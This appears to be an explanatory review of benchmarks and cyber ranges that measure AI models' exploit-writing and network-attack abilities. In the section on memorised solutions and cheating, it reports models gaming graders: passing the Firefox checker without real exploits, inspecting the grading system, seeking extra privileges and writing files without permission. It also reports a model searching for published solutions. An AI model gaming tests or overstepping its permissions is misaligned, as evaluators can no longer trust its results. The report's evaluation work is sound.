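The models in ExploitGym differed most on kernel vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 exploited 22, Mythos Preview exploited 12, and no other model exploited more than one. Mythos Preview had the highest total, but its kernel result is an exception to Cheng and colleagues' summary that it consistently outperformed every other model.

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) examines more closely where models get stuck. Its 45 tasks are based on 40 vulnerabilities in the Linux and Windows kernels, and each requires one building block of an exploit, such as reading protected memory or writing a chosen value to a chosen place. An automatic checker sets a new target for each run and inspects the kernel to see whether the model hit it, so crashing the kernel is not enough to pass.

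The model always gets a description of the flaw and the patch, and in one version of the test it also gets a proof of concept. Opus 4.6, the best model in the study, solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks and 1 of 20 Windows tasks without the proof of concept. With it, the model solved 23 Linux tasks and 8 Windows tasks. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in reaching the flaw.

Without a proof of concept, GPT-5.4 caused a crash or a similar fault on 17 of the Linux tasks but solved only 5, while Opus 4.6 caused one on 21 and solved 14. Jang and colleagues warn against concluding that Windows is safer than Linux, because the Windows tasks required a different building block and the model had no source code.

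Opus 4.6 did far better in Jang and colleagues' study than in ExploitGym, where it exploited one of 193 kernel vulnerabilities. ExploitGym requires a complete exploit, while Jang and colleagues ask for only one part. Together, the results suggest that by early 2026 a leading model could often write the parts of an exploit but almost never assemble them. Jang and colleagues tested neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5, so their study doesn't show how far newer models have closed that gap.

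### Theft measured in dollars

SCONE-bench scores models by how much money they could steal from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. The model has to find a vulnerability in each contract and write an exploit that takes the funds in a local simulation. Anthropic, which developed the benchmark with outside collaborators, converts the amount the model takes to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft from that contract.

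The version that Cheng and colleagues ran in May 2026 has 12 contracts, and each model gets eight attempts at each one. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12. It took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

A dollar score is easy to understand, but it gives most of the weight to the richest contracts. Suppose eleven contracts hold $1 million each and a twelfth holds $20 million. A model that exploits only the first eleven scores $11 million, while one that exploits only the twelfth scores $20 million and looks almost twice as capable. Something similar happened in the real test. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of Mythos Preview's lead to its exploiting every contract. Only one other model could exploit the truebit contract, and no other model could exploit makina.

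The same problem affects the growth figures. Cheng and colleagues plotted takings against each model's release date and found that they doubled every 1.1 months for models before Claude Opus 4.5, and every 0.7 months for those since. If the faster rate held for a year, takings would grow more than 100,000-fold. Exploiting a single contract that holds a lot of money can double a model's total, so these doubling times depend on how the money is spread across the 12 contracts as well as on how quickly models improve.

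Cheng and colleagues note that the trend has not yet reached the plateau they expected. The plateau must be close on this set of contracts, because once a model has exploited all 12, later models can raise the total only by extracting more money from the same contracts.

### The newest scores

OpenAI and Anthropic now use ExploitBench and ExploitGym to describe their leading models. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes results for both benchmarks. OpenAI rates the model at its Critical level for cybersecurity. The table shows these results alongside Anthropic's Firefox figures.

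| Model | Firefox test | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.0% | see below | 30.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.4% | – | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.4% | 70% | 22.0% |

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports an average of 11.80 of ExploitBench's 16 steps without reminders and 12.61 with them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives the equivalent scores for Mythos Preview as 9.55 and 9.90. Mythos 5.1 also achieved arbitrary code execution in 222 of 410 runs. The step scores are averages over single runs, and OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how it calculated its percentages, so the two can't be compared directly.

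When ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared in May, they could distinguish between models that older tests could not. Epoch AI noted that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had scored similarly on nearly saturated benchmarks, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Within months, a model had a perfect score on ExploitBench. The 42.4% score on ExploitGym still leaves room for improvement, although it is probably closer to the achievable maximum than it looks. Models may have improved further, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another upgrade on 9 November.

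### Memorised solutions and cheating

Because the vulnerabilities are public, a model may have read about them during training, and may have read complete exploits for some of them. Lee and Brumley designed their checks to make copying difficult. The test software changes the secret values and memory layout between rounds, and a step counts only if the exploit succeeds in all three, so an exploit with an address copied from a published account will fail. Lee and Brumley judged from the records that models were drawing on general techniques, much as a human researcher would, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

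One of Mythos Preview's exploits is good evidence that the model did more than recall. It worked almost every time, whereas the public exploits for the same vulnerability were unreliable. Lee had once privately discussed the technique it used with another researcher, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that no information about the technique was publicly available.

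Newer models may also have trained on the benchmarks themselves, which are now online. Lee and Brumley released ExploitBench's code in May 2026, along with full records of the public models' attempts, and Mythos 5.1's training data runs to June. No one has shown that such exposure raised Mythos 5.1's score, but it could not have affected Mythos Preview's.

OpenAI responded to similar worries by building a new version of ExploitBench using 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0%, down from 100% on the original, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, down from 78.5%. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, because the new test requires arbitrary code execution in V8 and in official releases of Chrome, which OpenAI says some of the vulnerabilities may not allow. Still, 39.0% is the better guide to what Astra can do with a flaw it hasn't seen. All 12 thefts in SCONE-bench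 likewise became public after the tested models' training data ended.

Models also try to pass tests without writing a real exploit. Ben Asher and colleagues had to strengthen the checker for the Firefox test several times because Claude kept satisfying it in ways that did not count as exploits. They eventually ran each exploit in a freshly downloaded copy of the engine on a separate system.

Lee and Brumley searched the records of 615 ExploitBench runs for signs of cheating. They found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, either guessed or left over from an earlier round. All of them failed because the memory layout changes. Some of these may have been poor exploits rather than attempts to cheat. In 19 other cases, a model tried to inspect the grading system or gain extra privileges, and in two it tried to write files where it had no permission. None of these attempts earned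 credit.

### Unequal scaffolds, limits and costs

In ExploitGym, each model runs in the scaffold its developer recommends, so the scores measure the model and scaffold together. Jang and colleagues tested how much the scaffold can matter by running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two of them with the same prompts, tools and limits. On Linux tasks with a proof of concept, it solved 19 of 25 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 10 in OpenCode. On the Windows tasks, it solved 5 in Claude Code and 6 in OpenCode.

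Using one scaffold for every model doesn't remove the problem, because models respond to it differently. With ExploitBench's automatic reminders, GPT-5.5 gained memory access inside the sandbox on 22 vulnerabilities, up from 13 without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's number fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors.

Testers also disagree about what to limit. ExploitGym limits time, which penalises a model when its provider's servers are slow. Lee and Brumley limited turns because they found that models needing similar numbers of turns could differ more than tenfold in the time they took. They thought 300 turns was enough, because weaker models had failed with widely varying numbers of turns left. That limit is no longer enough for every model. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 5.5% on the new vulnerabilities to the turn limit, and reports 11.5% with looser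 limits.

Neither kind of limit accounts for cost. Running Mythos Preview three times on each of ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities would cost about $25,000 at the average price per run, or roughly $1,400 for each vulnerability where it achieved arbitrary code execution. For comparison, Google's v8CTF programme offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these vulnerabilities against the version of V8 in use.

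Price per attempt can also be a misleading guide to the cost of a working exploit. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $21.76. But dividing the total cost by the number of successes gives about $260 per exploit for GPT-5.5, roughly a fifth of the $1,300 for Opus 4.6.

### Developers running their own models

Anthropic's own runs of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on ExploitGym differed slightly from the runs of other models. Cheng and colleagues state that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Nobody has measured the file's effect. It is unlikely to explain Mythos Preview's tenfold lead over Opus 4.6, but it could matter more for the much smaller gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

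The judging also differed between models. For most, Wang and colleagues used two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, and sent disagreements to people. They checked both judges against human experts on 58 runs. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, while Opus 4.6 made two mistakes, both times crediting a model with using the intended flaw when it had used another. The runs by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had only a Claude judge. Its error rate was low, but its errors would have inflated the strict count.

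By September, Anthropic was using a revised set of 869 tasks and having each model judge its own exploits. OpenAI removed the six-hour limit for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, though it says both models are fast enough for this to have little effect. Astra's lead of 12 percentage points over Mythos 5.1 is probably too large for these differences in method to explain, but the gap of 0.1 points between Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol is not meaningful.

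## How fast the capability is growing

Benchmark scores are a poor measure of how fast the capability is growing. They cannot exceed 100% however much models improve, and a ten-point gain on ExploitGym cannot be compared with a ten-point gain on Cybench. Researchers who want a growth rate therefore convert scores into a unit with no upper limit, usually the time a human expert would need for the same work.

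METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, published this method for software engineering in March 2025, and security researchers soon borrowed it. It produces a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human takes, not by the model's running time.

### How researchers estimate a time horizon

Researchers begin by finding out how long each task takes people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR did this for its 228 software tasks. Engineers typically made about four attempts at each task, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. It had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

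Models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a scoring program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, researchers fit a curve that links its chance of success, *p*, to the human time for the task, *T*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *T*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, going from 10 minutes to 20 lowers the odds by the same factor as going from four hours to eight.

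The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate. At 50% the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). At 80% the odds are four to one and the left side is about 1.39, so the horizon is 2^((*α* − 1.39)/*β*). Suppose a model has *α* = 4 and *β* = 0.8, with time in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 32 minutes and its 80% horizon is just under 10 minutes. Models can still complete some tasks longer than their horizon, and this one would complete about 18% of two-hour tasks.

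To get a growth rate, researchers plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *h*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is the number of months since then, and *d* is the doubling time. If *β* is the same for every model, the 50% and 80% horizons always differ by the same factor and have the same doubling time.

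### AISI's estimates

AISI applies the method to its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. The tasks test skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code), so the suite measures more than exploit writing.

AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resembled those in the suite and the model had 2.5 million tokens for each. With a doubling time of eight months, a 16-minute horizon grows to 16 × 2^(12/8), or about 45 minutes, after a year. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it grows to 16 × 2^(12/4.7), or about 94 minutes. After two years, the horizon is about two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster one.

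Both rates come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The eight-month figure dates from November 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows the 50% horizon growing from under ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. AISI treats eight months as an upper bound, so the true doubling time could have been shorter.

The 4.7-month figure, from February 2026, covers only the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). The different starting dates probably explain much of the gap between the two estimates, and AISI did not observe progress nearly doubling in speed over one winter.

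Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trend lines. When AISI published its results in May 2026, it could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and did not give a new doubling time that included the two models. In July, AISI still ranked their results among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing.

### Running out of difficult tasks

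AISI couldn't measure the exact size of the jump because its test suite had become too easy for the models. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth after AISI removed the token cap.

To estimate a model's horizon, researchers need tasks that the model sometimes fails. If a model succeeds at everything up to 12 hours, a curve that falls to 80% at one day fits the results about as well as one that falls to 80% at three days. AISI's estimates for the two models therefore have very large upper error bars.

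Even these estimates depend on the cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI kept the cap to compare new models with old ones, and without it the success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. On its simulated company networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks performance would keep improving beyond that. Because newer models gain the most from larger budgets, a trend measured at a small fixed budget probably understates how fast the capability available to a well-funded attacker has grown.

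A separate weakness is that there are only six long tasks. If those six happen to suit AI models unusually well, every long horizon is too high. AISI recalculated its trend leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This shows how much the trend depends on any single model, but it can't detect a problem with the tasks, because every model faced the same ones.

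More attempts at the same six tasks wouldn't help much either, because models tend to repeat their successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the attempts in METR's data were independent, a model would get the same result on every attempt for about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%.

The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the others, and it has only a few human times for the six longest. But if every estimate were twice the true value, every horizon would also be twice as long, and the doubling time would stay the same.

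Errors in experts' time estimates distort the trend if they grow with task length. Suppose experts estimate ten-minute tasks correctly but think four-hour tasks take eight hours. If models needed two years to progress from the shorter tasks to the longer ones, the true doubling time would be 5.2 months, but researchers would calculate 4.3 months.

### The Lyptus study

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), the main independent estimate for hacking, began as a hobby project. It applied METR's method to five sets of tasks, ranging from half-second terminal commands to a puzzle that took the fastest human team 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, meaning they were estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take humans six minutes. That horizon doubled about every five months.

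Peters, a software engineer without a background in security, listed the study's faults. AI models helped estimate most of the human times. Each model had only one attempt at each task, and on the puzzles it could use its tools at most 15 or 25 times. Only the Cybench puzzles had recorded human times, which came from the first team to solve each one. Such a team is faster than a typical expert, which makes a model's horizon look shorter. Peters used the Cybench times as reference points when estimating times for the other puzzles, so those estimates may have the same bias. After catching models searching the web for published solutions, Peters also restricted their network access.

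In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters announced a new version of the study, conducted with Jack Payne. Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the work led to the formation of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. Ten professional security practitioners took part this time. The researchers used seven existing or purpose-built benchmarks, including Cybench and CyberGym, and a set of 291 tasks whose time estimates the professionals calibrated.

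According to results quoted in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), the horizon doubled every 9.8 months across leading models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both released in 2026, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

The two studies can't be combined into one trend. Going from six minutes in mid-2025 to three hours in early 2026 would be a thirtyfold increase in less than a year, but neither study's doubling time implies much more than a fivefold increase in a full year. Most of the difference must come from changes in the tasks, the human times and the limits on the models.

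Lyptus also found that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase would take about ten months. Lyptus took this as a sign that it was still underestimating the rate of progress. That conclusion follows if older models would have gained less from the extra tokens, which is the pattern AISI has seen.

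The 10.5-hour figure is less reliable than the 3.1-hour one. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the study, lists no benchmark with a task longer than 6.8 hours, so 10.5 hours is an extrapolation beyond the tasks the model attempted. The summary also indicates that the researchers reran only the tasks the model had failed, so some of the improvement may have come from the second attempt.

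The kind of task also changes with its length. In the same summary, the shortest tasks are terminal commands that take an expert seconds, while the CyberGym tasks take roughly three to six and a half hours. A model whose horizon grows from one minute to four hours has moved from typing commands to reproducing memory flaws in large programs, which the single curve shows as growth in one skill.

### Comparing the rates

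METR's software tasks are a useful comparison because programming is a large part of writing exploits. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months. AISI calculated a more recent doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results, using 80% horizons since late 2024.

| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
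| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Since early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| METR | Software | 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR results, AISI's calculation | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

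The estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods. Lyptus got both its rates from the same study, and the one that starts in 2024 is much faster. All the estimates that start in 2024 give doubling times between four and six months, whether the tasks involve hacking or general programming. An exponential curve has a constant growth rate, so fitting one to the whole period since 2019 averages slow early growth with faster recent growth. The recent rates are therefore a better guide for planning the next year.

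The agreement between the recent estimates is encouraging, but they are not fully independent, because all three groups use METR's method and test many of the same models. They also share some weaknesses. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it describes its confidence intervals as "still very wide".

The horizon also depends on which people are timed. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a March 2025 contest for which 8,129 human teams registered. The organisers of its AI track calculated a horizon from the times of the top 1% of human teams. Average teams would presumably have taken longer on the same puzzles, so using their times would have given the same AI agents a longer horizon. The organisers could calculate a horizon because the agents still failed many of the puzzles.

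Measures that don't use human time can give very different rates. The 0.7-month doubling time for thefts in SCONE-bench, for example, doesn't mean that general hacking ability grew seven times as fast as AISI thought.

Mythos Preview stood out much less on software tasks than on hacking. Adding it to METR's results shortened AISI's calculated doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. The model's large jump may therefore have been specific to security work. But METR was also short of long tasks, so it could have missed part of a jump in software ability.

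### Whether equal jumps mean equal progress

A steady doubling time suggests that each doubling represents the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by reanalysing METR's results for 26 models. They used the results to estimate how a task's difficulty varies with the time it takes a human, rather than assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of that time. Their version predicted outcomes better than METR's formula did on tasks left out of the fitting.

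They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, so a model that could do the shorter ones could usually do the longer ones too. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, METR's assumption held up fairly well.

If AISI's tasks behaved the same way, Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon would fall within this range, and part of the rapid growth that followed would have been unusually easy. But Nguyen and Fithian studied software tasks, and cyber tasks could have a flat stretch elsewhere or none at all. AISI would need to run the same analysis on its own tasks to find out.

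The time a task takes people is also a weaker guide to its difficulty for models in some fields than in others. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to apply the method to video understanding, where the time people needed had little to do with whether models succeeded. AISI acknowledges a milder version of the problem in its own field, where models struggle with some tasks that take people little time and easily complete others that people find hard.

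### Epoch AI's index

In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, adapting a method it already used to track general AI progress. Like a time horizon, the method estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of models together. But Epoch AI does not use human times or convert the result into hours, so it can include tests for which nobody has timed human experts. The drawback is that a score has no meaning outside the index, so Epoch AI reports how far a model is ahead of or behind the trend.

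In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached a score that the trend since early 2025 would have reached in about November, roughly seven months later. The 90% confidence interval for that lead runs from 3 to 13 months. On AISI's February trend, 3 months is less than one doubling and 13 months is nearly three, so the index is better evidence that a jump happened than of its size. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of one to five months.

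Epoch AI had to correct for benchmarks on which nobody could score 100%. For ExploitGym, it asked the benchmark's creators, who estimated that 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities were exploitable with standard defences off. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as the maximum score, and found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

Besides exploit writing, the index includes one test of defence, one of turning plain instructions into terminal commands, and CyberGym, which requires a model only to cause a crash. But much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-bench and AISI's simulated networks, all of which require a model to exploit something. Epoch AI's conclusion that the model was a major advance in developing exploits is therefore well supported.

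Some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, partly because benchmarks were saturated and partly because, as Epoch AI found, some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities, partly because no unsaturated public benchmark measured that skill. It looked at the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations, which was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the model's release, but also with a large increase in spending, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

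Epoch AI judged that the model's main advantages in this kind of work were raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws were serious. Its skill at exploitation probably contributed to both, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. A growth rate for exploit writing therefore shouldn't be applied to finding flaws, where earlier models were already strong.

### Forecasting from a trend

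AISI calls its exponential curve "an imperfect model" and says it is neither a prediction nor a law. The curve describes how horizons grew under particular conditions but doesn't explain why. Release dates also add some noise. Anthropic, for example, was using a version of Mythos Preview internally six weeks before announcing it, nearly a third of AISI's 4.7-month doubling time.

Forecasts based on these trends have mostly been too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster recalls predicting that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, which was already above the long-run trend. Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, the old rate, it would pass 30 hours by December. The forecaster didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, since there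 are few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of them are guesses.

A narrower skill, answering without first writing out any reasoning, also grew faster than forecast. Researchers who used data up to April 2026 expected the time horizon for this skill to exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra's time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate was rough because Astra had nearly saturated that test too.

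Growth could also slow. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that the fast pace since 2024 came from a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. On that view, progress should return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of all computing and can no longer grow so quickly. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are evidence against a slowdown in the first months of 2026, but they don't rule out one in 2027.

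Settling such questions requires longer tasks, which are expensive to build because several experts must each spend days on a task before the average means much. Nguyen and Fithian doubt that METR's approach can easily extend beyond the roughly 30-hour tasks it has now. They also see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with human time in the same way. METR added no new models to its chart after Mythos Preview in May 2026.

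Since then, most evidence of continued growth has come from comparing models on harder tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on challenges labelled easy, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, so the test can still measure further improvement.

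These results show substantial progress from one model to the next, but calculating a doubling time would require knowing how long the tasks take humans. The difficulty labels can't replace that information, because GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels evidently didn't reflect how hard the challenges were for the model. In early December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned British organisations about the pace of change. The same week, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had built.

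## Simulated company networks and accidents during testing

A working exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program or machine. To steal a company's research, the attacker also has to learn what else is on the network, choose the next machine to attack, gain the access it requires, and find another way when a step fails. Testers use a simulated network, called a cyber range, to test a model on the whole sequence. They set a goal, such as retrieving a protected piece of data, and the model works towards it alone until it succeeds or uses up its budget.

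Linking steps is hard because small chances of failure compound. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and a model has a 95% chance of completing each one. If any failure ends the attack, the model completes it 0.95^32, or 19%, of the time. If the model can detect a failure and retry that step once with the same chance of success, it completes each step 99.75% of the time and the whole attack 92% of the time. In practice a retry helps less, because models tend to repeat their failures. Even so, a range can distinguish between two models that write exploits equally well if one recovers better from mistakes.

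### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In the spring of 2026, AISI was using two ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery in a plant. AISI built a weak path into each range for models to find, gave the models initial access to the network, and included no defenders.

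No publicly released model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview then finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 and was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

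Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. Two models that each had a 45% chance of finishing a range would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence that it had improved, because no earlier model had finished that range.

Counting only complete attacks also hides how far the failed attempts got, so AISI tracks how many of the 32 steps a model completes as it uses up its 100-million-token budget. In July it warned that developers and policymakers who rely on lower-budget tests risk underestimating models. "The most informative evaluations may be expensive," it said in a briefing summarised in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

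### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its next range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The range has no intentionally planted route to compromise, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A model that failed might therefore have been looking for a route that didn't exist.

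*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network as having three separately administered parts, for the company's offices, its IT management and its research. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that guards individual machines. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without login details for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research part. AISI told the models only this goal.

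GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed in every run. A route evidently existed, since the other two models succeeded, and AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have found one with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

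| Range | Network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Company, planted route | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Company, planted route | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Company, planted route | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control, planted route | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
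| Zero Energy | Hardened company, no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company, no planted route | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company, no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Its median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, both about 60% lower than GPT-6 Astra's medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

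Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Some coverage compared the model's five hours with AISI's five months, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model spent five hours passing the test, while AISI spent five months building it. To compare the model with human attackers, AISI would have to time skilled people on the same network.

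AISI was also struck that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI calls this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before. The earlier ranges may not have required it, since a model could finish them by finding the weak path AISI had left. AISI has not yet run other companies' models on Zero Energy, so it can't say whether this behaviour is unique to OpenAI's models.

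### How far the result applies to real companies

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI therefore draws no conclusion about whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause damage in a live network. The median run lasted 15 hours, so an alert security team might have had many chances to notice the attack and cut off the affected machines.

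Tests by Irregular suggest that active defenders would affect the results. On short tasks that simulate network attacks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. On evasion tasks, they scored 52% and 51%, so the newer model had hardly improved at the skill that Zero Energy didn't test. Doing well on separate steps, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, also doesn't guarantee success on a whole range.

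AISI also misconfigured the network, giving the models more access to internal systems than it had intended. They still lacked login details, but they effectively started with a foothold that an outside attacker would first have had to gain. The result is good evidence that the models could move through a hardened network after a break-in, but it doesn't show whether they could have broken in. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version of the range by starting some runs outside the network and others from an existing foothold.

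Other conditions made the range unlike a typical company. AISI turned off one group of Windows security features because they worked poorly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users. A smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in but less to search, so it is unclear whether its size helped the models.

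AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off and used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so members of the public would not get the same results. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". It didn't try to find the best possible scaffold, budget or human guidance, so an attacker with fewer restrictions might do better.

These limits matter for OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical, the top level in its safety policy. OpenAI says a model can qualify if, given only a high-level goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack "against hardened targets" from start to finish. AISI says its results support the rating, but Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if a network without active defenders counts as hardened but not fully hardened, though OpenAI's definition doesn't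 include that distinction.

### The NCSC's advice

The NCSC responded on 1 December, the day AISI published its results. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's basic security standards, but it did not treat the results as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It added that defenders could probably detect such attacks, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Detection helps only if someone acts in time, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run was short enough to finish in a single night.

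The NCSC told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. Its advice to technical staff has three parts:

- Remove internet access from every system that doesn't need it. Monitor the rest continuously and install security updates "within hours (rather than days)".
- Replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that staff can't scan, update or monitor. Until then, assume that an attacker may already control them.
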